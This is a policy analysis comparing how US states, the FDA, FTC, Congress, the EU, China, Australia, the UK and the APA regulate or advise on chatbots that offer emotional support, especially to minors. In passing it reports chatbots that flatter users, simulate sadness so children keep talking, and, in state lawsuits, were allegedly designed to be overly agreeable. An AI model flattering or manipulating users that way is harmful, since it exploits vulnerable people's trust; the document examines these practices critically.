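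From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbots must turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations for them by default. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and the company must promote the controls to parents with reminders and tutorials. The memory rules are somewhat looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company that excludes children need only check users' ages and publish how it does so.

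The crisis protocol requires more than a referral. If the company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent (unless that could put the child at serious risk) or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must warn children with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent, and must tell the child if it does.

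SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Two directly concern emotional support. One is encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The other is trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the product is designed for that purpose and subject to federal medical device and health privacy rules. The law does not forbid a chatbot to comfort an upset child.

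Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. Larger companies must also pay for independent audits, the first by January 2029. Auditors must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work, which could provide some of the evidence missing from the debate, but the public will see only a high-level summary. Prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. This avoids the uncertainty in several therapy laws about what counts as a single violation. A child who has suffered actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress.

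SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but their replacements apply only from July. Read literally, the two laws seem to require no break reminders for teenagers during the six months in between. The general crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

New York's second law, S9051B, begins with a much broader definition than its first. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A tool for customer service, research or technical help is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so ordinary general-purpose chatbots are included. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies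 about nine weeks to prepare. It restricts twelve kinds of feature for under-18s, each of which has only a partial equivalent, or none, in California:

| Restricted in New York if the chatbot... | Nearest rule in SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| (a) suggests that it is a real or fictional person or character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | Measures against claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
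| (b) states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | Measures against romantic interest and claims of special understanding |
| (c) offers personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | Measures against asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going |
| (d) engages in flattery or sycophancy | Measures against praise out of proportion to the context |
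| (e) asks about or discusses the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | None |
| (f) uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Memory off by default, with an exception for safety |
| (g) deceives minors about being mechanical and non-sentient | Periodic notice that it is AI |
| (h) has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation | None |
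| (i) endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Measures against encouraging the same harms, or harm to others |
| (j) encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and adults | Measures against discouraging a child from confiding in adults, or helping to hide use |
| (k) puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Time limits, and measures against discouraging breaks |
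| (l) produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Measures against obscene and sexual abuse material |

A company may provide these features only to users it has established are adults. It must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Users may declare themselves minors but must prove that they are adults. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that every user therefore gets the child's version until proven an adult.

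Unlike a disclosure, these limits do not depend on what the child knows or concludes. (Whether the restricted features do cause harm is a separate question, for the later section on product design.)

### One conversation under two sets of rules

Suppose that in September 2027, when both states' rules are in force, a 15-year-old boy is using a general-purpose chatbot to finish a chemistry worksheet. At about 9 p.m., he mentions that his friends have stopped speaking to him.

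The chatbot may respond in both states. New York should allow a sympathetic sentence as a direct response because he raised the subject. If he goes back to the chemistry and the chatbot later asks how he is feeling, it has probably broken New York's rule (e). California has no such rule. When he admits that he started the quarrel, a reply such as "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is risky in New York. The example comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, which Brinsa reports as saying that it could be either encouragement or forbidden flattery. California prohibits praise only when it is out of proportion to the context, and this reply seems proportionate.

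Suppose a user asks whether the chatbot thinks he should apologise. In New York, the chatbot may not give its answer as a personal opinion, even though he asked for one, so it has to set out reasons on each side or describe what often helps. In California, it can tell him that apologising seems a good idea. Adding that he can always come to it when he feels low would conflict with the rules in both states, because New York's bar it from implying a personal relationship and California's bar it from encouraging him to rely on it for emotional support.

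In California, a chatbot ends a minor's session at a one-hour limit unless a parent has changed it. The limit applies to each company separately, so the minor can then open another company's chatbot. New York does not limit how long minors can use chatbots.

Before he stops, he writes that it might be easier not to wake up tomorrow, "lol". If the software recognises this as a suicidal thought, California requires the company to refer him to help. If the company judges the danger to be credible and imminent, it must also notify a linked parent or connect him directly to a crisis service. New York law is less clear. S9051B forbids the chatbot to promote suicide or discourage him from seeking help, but does not require a referral. The 2025 law does, but its narrower definition of an AI companion includes both memory and unprompted questions about feelings. A company that removes those features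 for minors, as the new law demands, could argue that the children's version is no longer an AI companion and needs no crisis protocol. A court might well reject that argument, and a prudent company would keep the protocol anyway. The legislature could have avoided the question by attaching the crisis duty to the new definition.

If a boy tells a chatbot one night about a quarrel and mentions not waking up, New York's rule bars the chatbot from using either remark when he writes again the next afternoon, so he has to start over. The rule makes it harder for a chatbot to pass for an old friend, but it has no exception for safety. Brinsa relays the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut candy bar the next. The rule would also make it difficult to notice that a child has hinted at suicide three evenings in a row, a pattern that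 the escalation rules in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia are meant to catch. California also turns memory off by default, but it lets the company use information it needs to keep the child safe.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

New York's wording is the easiest to criticise. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law applies to a feature that produces a forbidden reply "at any point", and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. If a chatbot sent ten million replies a month to children in New York and broke a rule once in 100,000, the company would face a maximum penalty of $2.5 million a month for 100 violations. The company could argue that a stray sentence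 is not a "design feature", and a court may agree, but California's requirement of reasonable measures makes companies' obligations much clearer.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language raises free speech concerns and may force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, Brinsa reports. The concern about tutoring is plausible, because a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class suggests it is a real person, and one that presents itself as a tutor may imply a professional relationship.

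S9051B itself could well face a First Amendment challenge, because NetChoice has already attacked two of New York's social media laws. It sued on 13 November over warning labels that the state would force websites to display (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A disclosure that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend than a label discouraging people from using a website, because the disclosure is plainly true. NetChoice's other suit is more relevant to chatbots because it seeks to block the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*), and S9051B uses the age checks developed under that act. If NetChoice won, S9051B would still have age checks under its own fallback standard, but companies could use the same arguments against that standard.

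Age checks also raise a privacy problem. To identify minors, a company must ask adults to prove their age, and some adults use chatbots because they can confide anonymously. New York reduces the risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately and use it for nothing else, with some legal exceptions. Adults who still don't trust the process can decline the check, but they then get a chatbot that loses its memory of their conversations every twelve hours.

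In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier draft, partly because it would deprive minors of educational technology. The council also urged legislators to let the 2025 law work first and objected to a private right to sue, which the final version omits. In California, the Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119 too prescriptive, American Innovators Network said it would burden startups, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said the twin bill in the Assembly did too little to protect children, according to the California State Assembly. The audit exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million, which lasts until 2032, partly addresses the concern about startups.

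The sponsors mostly respond by citing the deaths. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, said that legislators could no longer tell parents they were not taking their children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of California's bill, called Adam Raine's death "not an edge case" but a warning, and said that companies design these platforms to create dependency, in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). The memorandum for S9051B gives a more specific reason, describing chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user tries to leave, so that guilt keeps the child talking. No one has defended that practice much, but the law also forbids many very different practices.

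The worry remains that some children will lose a source of comfort. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell no one. If a company decides that excluding minors is cheaper than complying, or its chatbot becomes so stiff that teenagers give up on it, some of them will talk to a parent or friend instead, and others will talk to nobody. Melinda Person, who leads the state teachers' union, said that children deserve to build "real human connections without technology getting in the way" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). This assumes that technology is what prevents those connections, which may not be true for a boy whose friends have stopped speaking to him. The laws direct children like him to adults and crisis lines but do nothing to make school counsellors available, and no one yet knows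 how many of these children would find help elsewhere.

### Enforcement and lawsuits so far

There is little sign yet of enforcement under the companion statutes, most of which take effect only in 2027. When New York's first law came into force in November 2025, Governor Hochul reminded companies of it in an open letter, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). S9051B will give the state's attorney general, Letitia James, a larger role. Her office helped write the bill, according to a New York State Senate press release, and it alone can enforce the law and extend the list of restricted features. It can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which might worry a large company more than a fine.

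Families and state attorneys general have meanwhile sued chatbot companies without relying on these statutes. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors in January 2026 (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI. Kentucky's attorney general reportedly brought the first state suit against a companion chatbot company (JD Supra, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*), and Florida's sued OpenAI in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use the Florida case as a model and legislators to learn from it which practices they might prohibit.

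On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to how ChatGPT works. They filed soon after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

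The eight suits rely on general consumer protection law, which has long prohibited deceiving customers. The attorneys general of Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska sued without waiting for their states' companion chatbot laws, which take effect in 2027. If they win, a judge could order OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering for adults as well as minors. New York's restrictions on flattery, by contrast, protect adults only until they prove their age.

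## National rules in the United States, Europe, China and Australia

National governments could in principle fill the gaps in American state laws, but most have dealt with chatbots through laws written for other things, such as medical devices, pornography or social media. China is the exception, with a regulation on emotional chatbots in force since July 2026. Elsewhere, whether emotional support from a chatbot is regulated depends largely on what the company claims its product does, what the chatbot might show a child, or whether users could mistake it for a person.

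### When the FDA treats a chatbot as a medical device

US federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software from this definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer a product's intended use from the company's claims and the product's design and distribution, according to the FDA briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

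Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, dated 6 January, a company may advertise a wellness app for managing stress or boosting self-esteem, but not as help in treating an anxiety disorder. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may still refer to "living well with anxiety" if the company presents this as part of a healthy lifestyle. The makers of the panic app discussed earlier could bring it closer to a wellness product by selling it for relaxation, but a programme that diagnoses panic disorder would still be evidence of a medical purpose.

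The wellness policy covers only low-risk products. A product does not qualify if it pierces the skin, if a surgeon must implant it, or if its technology could endanger people without specific controls, as lasers and radiation can. None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot, and the dangers it describes are physical, such as burns and infections, but one could argue that the last exclusion applies to a chatbot that misreads a suicidal message. The FDA also warns that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

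Slides by the FDA (2025) give an example for each of three levels of oversight. An app with daily motivational tips is not a medical device. An app that offers a coping "Skill of the Day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety may be a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against it. An app that delivers computerised behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's treatment gets full oversight.

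By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, reports that the agency's list had grown to 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026 but still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. No generative chatbot therefore qualified for the exceptions that Vermont and Rhode Island make for FDA-authorised products.

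### The advisory committee and the discussion paper

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should judge generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The exclusion followed from the agency's legal powers, but it left out the products that most people use.

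The FDA's first hypothetical product was a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could shorten waits and widen access, but they also worried that it would miss signs of harm, give bad advice or be overused. They wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and to measure how often it missed a safety event. The label should disclose that the user is dealing with AI, state what the device cannot do and warn against excessive use.

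Committee members considered the device much riskier if people could get it without a prescription. For people with an existing diagnosis, they would consider non-prescription access only in mild cases. For people without a diagnosis, the device would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which the committee thought current systems could not do reliably. It saw the greatest risk in a device that diagnosed and treated several "sadness-related" conditions on its own. For children and adolescents, the committee wanted large paediatric trials and continuous supervision by clinicians, even if the device was prescribed.

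The riskiest of these hypothetical products closely resembles how people already use general-purpose chatbots. People with no diagnosis describe their sadness to a chatbot, and it offers explanations and advice without a prescription, a trial or a label. Because its maker does not *intend* it to treat depression, the maker does not have to provide the evidence that the committee would demand from a company that did.

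Speakers disagreed about whether the wellness category makes sense for chatbots. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing guidance and said his company repeatedly tells users the app cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, replied that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is more convincing, because a user's condition can change while the company's description of the app stays the same. Still, a stronger crisis protocol might address that problem at lower cost than full device review.

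The best evidence for a chatbot treatment came from a randomised trial of Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth developed from material written by experts in cognitive behavioural therapy. Therabot produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but the researchers read every message and intervened when necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and is weaker evidence about one that a company runs without supervision.

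The committee also discussed whether users would heed messages from a device. Brooke Trainum, of a professional association, said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that regulators may have to limit what these systems are allowed to do. Both gave opinions based on experience, not experimental results. Bhatt instead stressed education, saying that patients must understand how to use such technologies safely before they get them.

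On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering generative AI devices of every kind. The paper is expressly not guidance, even in draft. It proposes to judge risk by how far the software goes from supplying information towards acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. The second criterion is hard to apply to emotional support because, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, there is no right answer to check against. For example, a chatbot that agrees every night that a user's friends are selfish may never produce an output anyone could mark as wrong.

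The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency did not explain which functions count as devices. The FDA did say that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and that developers of the underlying models could voluntarily file information about them. It also asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The main guidance took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

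### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act even if a company makes no medical claims. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to supply information about chatbots that act as companions, including what they had done to test the chatbots' safety, limit harm to children and tell users and parents about the risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the orders also cover how companies design characters and measure user engagement. The responses could provide unusually good evidence on product design, because outsiders rarely see such records. But the inquiry is a study, not a prosecution, and DLA Piper notes that the FTC often takes years to publish its studies. The FTC has since opened a separate, broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic,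 OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

One of the seven companies, Character.AI, is now bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced on 14 October that 40 attorneys general had asked for safeguards in any sale. They are concerned about stored conversations in which users described their mental health and relationships, sometimes to characters that presented themselves as therapists. Character.AI had also voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and a buyer could reverse those restrictions.

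The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to tell all users that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). As of late June, the full Senate had not yet voted on it. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

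The dispute over the GUARD Act is mostly about what counts as a "companion". *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the definition covers any chatbot designed to show empathy and provide emotional support, and so would keep children off chatbots altogether. Hawley denies this. ITIF also objects that the bill gives parents no say and that some children benefit from chatbots as tutors or coaches. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups have criticised the language as too broad. If the critics are right about the definition, the bill would be stricter than New York's and California's laws, which both let a child use a chatbot with some features removed.

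### The European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects it to companion apps, but it also applies to general-purpose chatbots. Companies need not tell users they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, an exception similar to California's for adults. The article does not require reminders, and it does not help users who are attached to a chatbot even though they know it is a machine.

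Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

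These conditions would make most cases about emotional support difficult. New York's legislators complained about chatbots that simulate sadness when the user tries to leave. The technique looks manipulative, but keeping someone online for another twenty minutes is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if it contributed to months of isolation, but would have to prove the connection. The first ban is even harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy, because it can arise from training without anyone choosing it as a technique. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, though a lawyer might try to argue that it is a social situation.

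Data protection law has had a more visible effect so far. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, partly over its age checks.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, covers fewer people than its title suggests. It applies to the staff of organisations that supply or use AI systems, and to other people who operate those systems for them. If a university runs a support chatbot, Article 4 covers the employees who manage it but not the students who confide in it. It also does not cover people who use ChatGPT at home.

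Amendments this year weakened Article 4 without changing whom it covers. The original text required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final compromise, part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Organisations must still take measures to *support* the development of literacy, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the German learning platform KI-Campus, which welcomed the decision to keep the duty.

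The same package delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The package kept the duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI and the bans on manipulation.

### China

China directly regulates emotional relationships between users and AI. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating while offering emotional care, companionship or support. Exemptions include services for work, education and scientific research. Companies must detect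 emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use, and they may not train AI on sensitive personal data from these conversations, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the Measures. It would have required companies to assess how dependent each user had become, show a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Users could have continued after the reminder, unlike under California's one-hour session limit for children. These terms were issued for consultation and may differ from the requirements of the final Measures.

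A duty to curb addictive use protects adults as well as children, even if they know nothing about AI. But a company can detect distress or dependence only by analysing what people write and how often, so the duty requires close monitoring of conversations that users may think of as private. American crisis protocols also require monitoring, but only for signs of suicide or self-harm. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest alongside individual rights among the Chinese government's stated aims, so users in China might reasonably wonder who else will learn what the software detects about them.

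### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia regulates companion chatbots through its rules on adult content. Industry drafted the Age-Restricted Material Codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, made them enforceable by registering them. According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026), the codes focus on images and videos but also cover companion chatbots. Since March 2026, companies must either stop these chatbots from generating sexually explicit and similar material or check users' ages. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety.

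The regulator had some effect even before the codes began. In October 2025 it sent four companion companies legal notices asking how they protected children, and some have since improved their age checks. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* justifies the codes partly by citing allegations that chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. But a chatbot can encourage a 15-year-old to rely on it for comfort every night without producing any restricted material. Codes about content barely address that relationship, whereas California's new law addresses it directly.

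The United Kingdom has given its ministers powers to regulate chatbots, but the effect depends on the regulations they make. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services on which users encounter one another's content. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast-tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that a standalone chatbot does not fit neatly into either category. In February 2026 the government promised to close this loophole. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April, and chatbots are set to come under the existing rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects ministers to amend the Online Safety Act using their powers under the Crime and Policing Act and a second act on children's wellbeing.

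In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker complained that the power did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and gave the family of a harmed child no recourse. The limit to illegal content matters a good deal for emotional support. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so a rule on illegal content could address the worst replies, but it would not cover flattery, bad advice about a marriage or warm invitations to keep chatting, which are legal.

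### What each system regulates

| Rule | What brings a chatbot under it | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA device law | The maker's medical purpose | Review before sale, except for the lowest-risk devices | In force; policy on generative AI under discussion |
| US: GUARD Act | Companionship and the user's age; disclosure applies to all chatbots | No companions for minors | Bill, approved in committee on 30 April 2026 |
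| EU: Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | Disclosure, unless obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Ban | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU: Article 4 | An organisation's supply or use of AI | Support for staff literacy | Amended 27 July 2026 |
| China: Interim Measures | A human-like emotional relationship | Distress detection, crisis intervention, curbs on addictive use | In force since 15 July 2026 |
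| Australia: online safety codes | Age-restricted content | Blocking or age checks, and crisis information | In force since March 2026 |
| UK: Crime and Policing Act | Illegal content | Depends on regulations | Power enacted April 2026 |

The twenty-year-old who talks to a general-purpose chatbot most nights would notice very little effect from these rules, because she is an adult, the company makes no medical claim, she knows that she is talking to software, and nothing in the conversation is obscene or illegal. China's rules come closest to covering her situation, but they might exempt a product that its maker presents as an assistant for work or study. That exemption becomes less convincing the more she uses the product for comfort. The research institute Data & Society identifies the same difficulty in American device law. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental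 Health Medical Devices* reports that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, regardless of what the makers intended.

Regulators could address this difficulty by considering how people use a product as well as how its company describes it. That would probably bring every large general-purpose chatbot under medical device law, since each is bound to have some depressed users, and the FDA would have to review products that people also use to write code and plan holidays. It seems more practical to require any chatbot that discusses feelings to handle a crisis competently, without requiring its maker to prove that it treats depression. Several American states already do something similar for the products their laws cover.

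None of these national rules requires anyone to teach the public how to use a chatbot for emotional support. The AI Act makes raising public awareness a task for the EU institutions, according to Digital Watch, but gives users no right to instruction. In the United States, Bhatt's condition that patients should first understand the technology could become part of a device's label or training, but only for products the FDA regulates. People who confide in an ordinary chatbot have to get advice on using it elsewhere, perhaps from a doctor or therapist who has thought about the issue.

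## Guidance from professional bodies

Professional bodies cannot fine chatbot companies, but they can advise clinicians and the public on how to deal with chatbots. The most detailed advice is probably the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*. The American Psychological Association (APA), which represents psychologists in the United States, published it in November 2025 with the help of fifteen experts. The advisory covers any product that consumers use for mental health support, even if the maker did not intend that use, so it includes the general-purpose chatbots that medical device law mostly leaves out.

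### The APA's eight recommendations

| Recommendation | Evidence or argument the APA gives |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy | Some purpose-built tools are associated with fewer self-reported symptoms, but large, high-quality trials are lacking |
| 2. Prevent unhealthy relationships and dependence | 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person |
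| 3. Protect privacy | People may feel less stigma when they confide in an AI, but companies record what they write |
| 4. Protect users from false claims, misinformation and bias | Research suggests that sycophantic chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident |
| 5. Add safeguards for children and vulnerable people | A chatbot may feed existing problems, such as the search for reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder |
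| 6. Teach AI and digital literacy | No study cited |
| 7. Fund rigorous research | Trials need better comparisons than a waiting list, and longer follow-up |
| 8. Do not let AI distract from repairing human care | Staff shortages, unequal access and paperwork that exhausts clinicians |

In its first recommendation, the APA opposes replacing a therapist with a chatbot or app, but it accepts that these tools may supplement treatment by a human. Its opposition rests partly on a lack of evidence. The favourable studies did not include general-purpose chatbots, and research on those has used methods too weak to support firm conclusions. This justifies caution, but it does not show that general-purpose chatbots do more harm than good for the average user.

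The sixth recommendation matters most for the question of whether knowledge protects people. The APA calls literacy "a critical first step" in preventing risk, yet cites nothing to show that lessons have prevented any. It wants parents and teachers to explain that chatbots predict text and do not understand their users, that many are designed to keep people engaged, and where else to find help. (Actual courses come in the next section.)

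The American Psychological Association advises users to tell their health providers which chatbots they use, leave identifying details out of their chats, and watch for signs of overreliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding their use or spending too much time on it. Hiding use is a doubtful sign of overreliance, because the survey by McBain and colleagues suggests that secrecy is normal even among light users. The association also advises parents to talk openly with their children about chatbots and look out for changes in sleep, withdrawal from friends, or mentions of an AI friend.

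The APA's longest lists of recommendations are for developers and legislators. It wants developers to state clearly that the user is talking to an AI that cannot replace professional care, suggest breaks, limit the chatbot's memory and make it seem less human. Independent auditors should check any model intended for mental health support before its release. The APA says legislators should ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, make the most protective privacy settings the default, and set standards for each kind of product according to how people use it. Several states have since adopted some of these measures, including a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals in Tennessee and memory limits for minors in New York and California.

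The Jed Foundation, an American youth mental health charity, welcomed the advisory but is stricter about AI companions. Its *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* calls them too risky for minors, whereas the APA asks for independent testing and age-appropriate design. Jed also wants chatbots to repeat during the conversation that they are not human, because it considers a notice beside the chat inadequate. It says teenagers may use AI for brainstorming, practising skills or finding general information, but should take extreme or confusing advice to a trusted adult. Some teenagers have no such adult, and the APA observes that a chatbot may be the only outlet that feels safe to a young person in a difficult home. Neither organisation offers that person much beyond better services in future.

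### What a clinician is asked to do

The APA wants clinicians to bring up chatbot use themselves. Shaddy Saba and William Weeks made the same proposal in *JAMA Psychiatry*, according to Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026). Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, compares asking about it to routine questions about sleep, exercise and alcohol. The clinician should ask out of curiosity, because a client who feels judged will stop talking. The answer may reveal what causes the client stress, or a conversation with a spouse that the client is using the chatbot to avoid.

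*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), written by Canadian psychiatrists, turns this advice into an interview guide. It suggests questions under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Clinicians need not ask every patient every question. A patient who spends hours a day seeking reassurance from ChatGPT may need much more discussion than one who uses it to summarise lecture notes.

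Suppose the twenty-year-old student who talks to a chatbot most nights reaches the top of her university's six-week waiting list. The counsellor asks about sleep, then mentions that many students talk to ChatGPT when they feel low and asks whether she ever does. "A bit," she says. The counsellor asks what it is good for. The student says that it is awake when nobody else is, that it understands about her flatmate, and that last night it agreed the flatmate was being selfish.

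The counsellor now knows the chatbot meets two needs, company late at night and support in the quarrel. She asks what the flatmate would say about the quarrel, and the student admits they haven't discussed it. The counsellor explains that the chatbot's replies about the flatmate aren't worth much, because chatbots tend to agree with the user and this one has only the student's side of the story.

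The student has typed her flatmate's full name and the dose of her own medication into the chatbot. The counsellor explains that the company stores these messages and may use them to train its models, and suggests leaving out names, checking the privacy settings and deleting old conversations.

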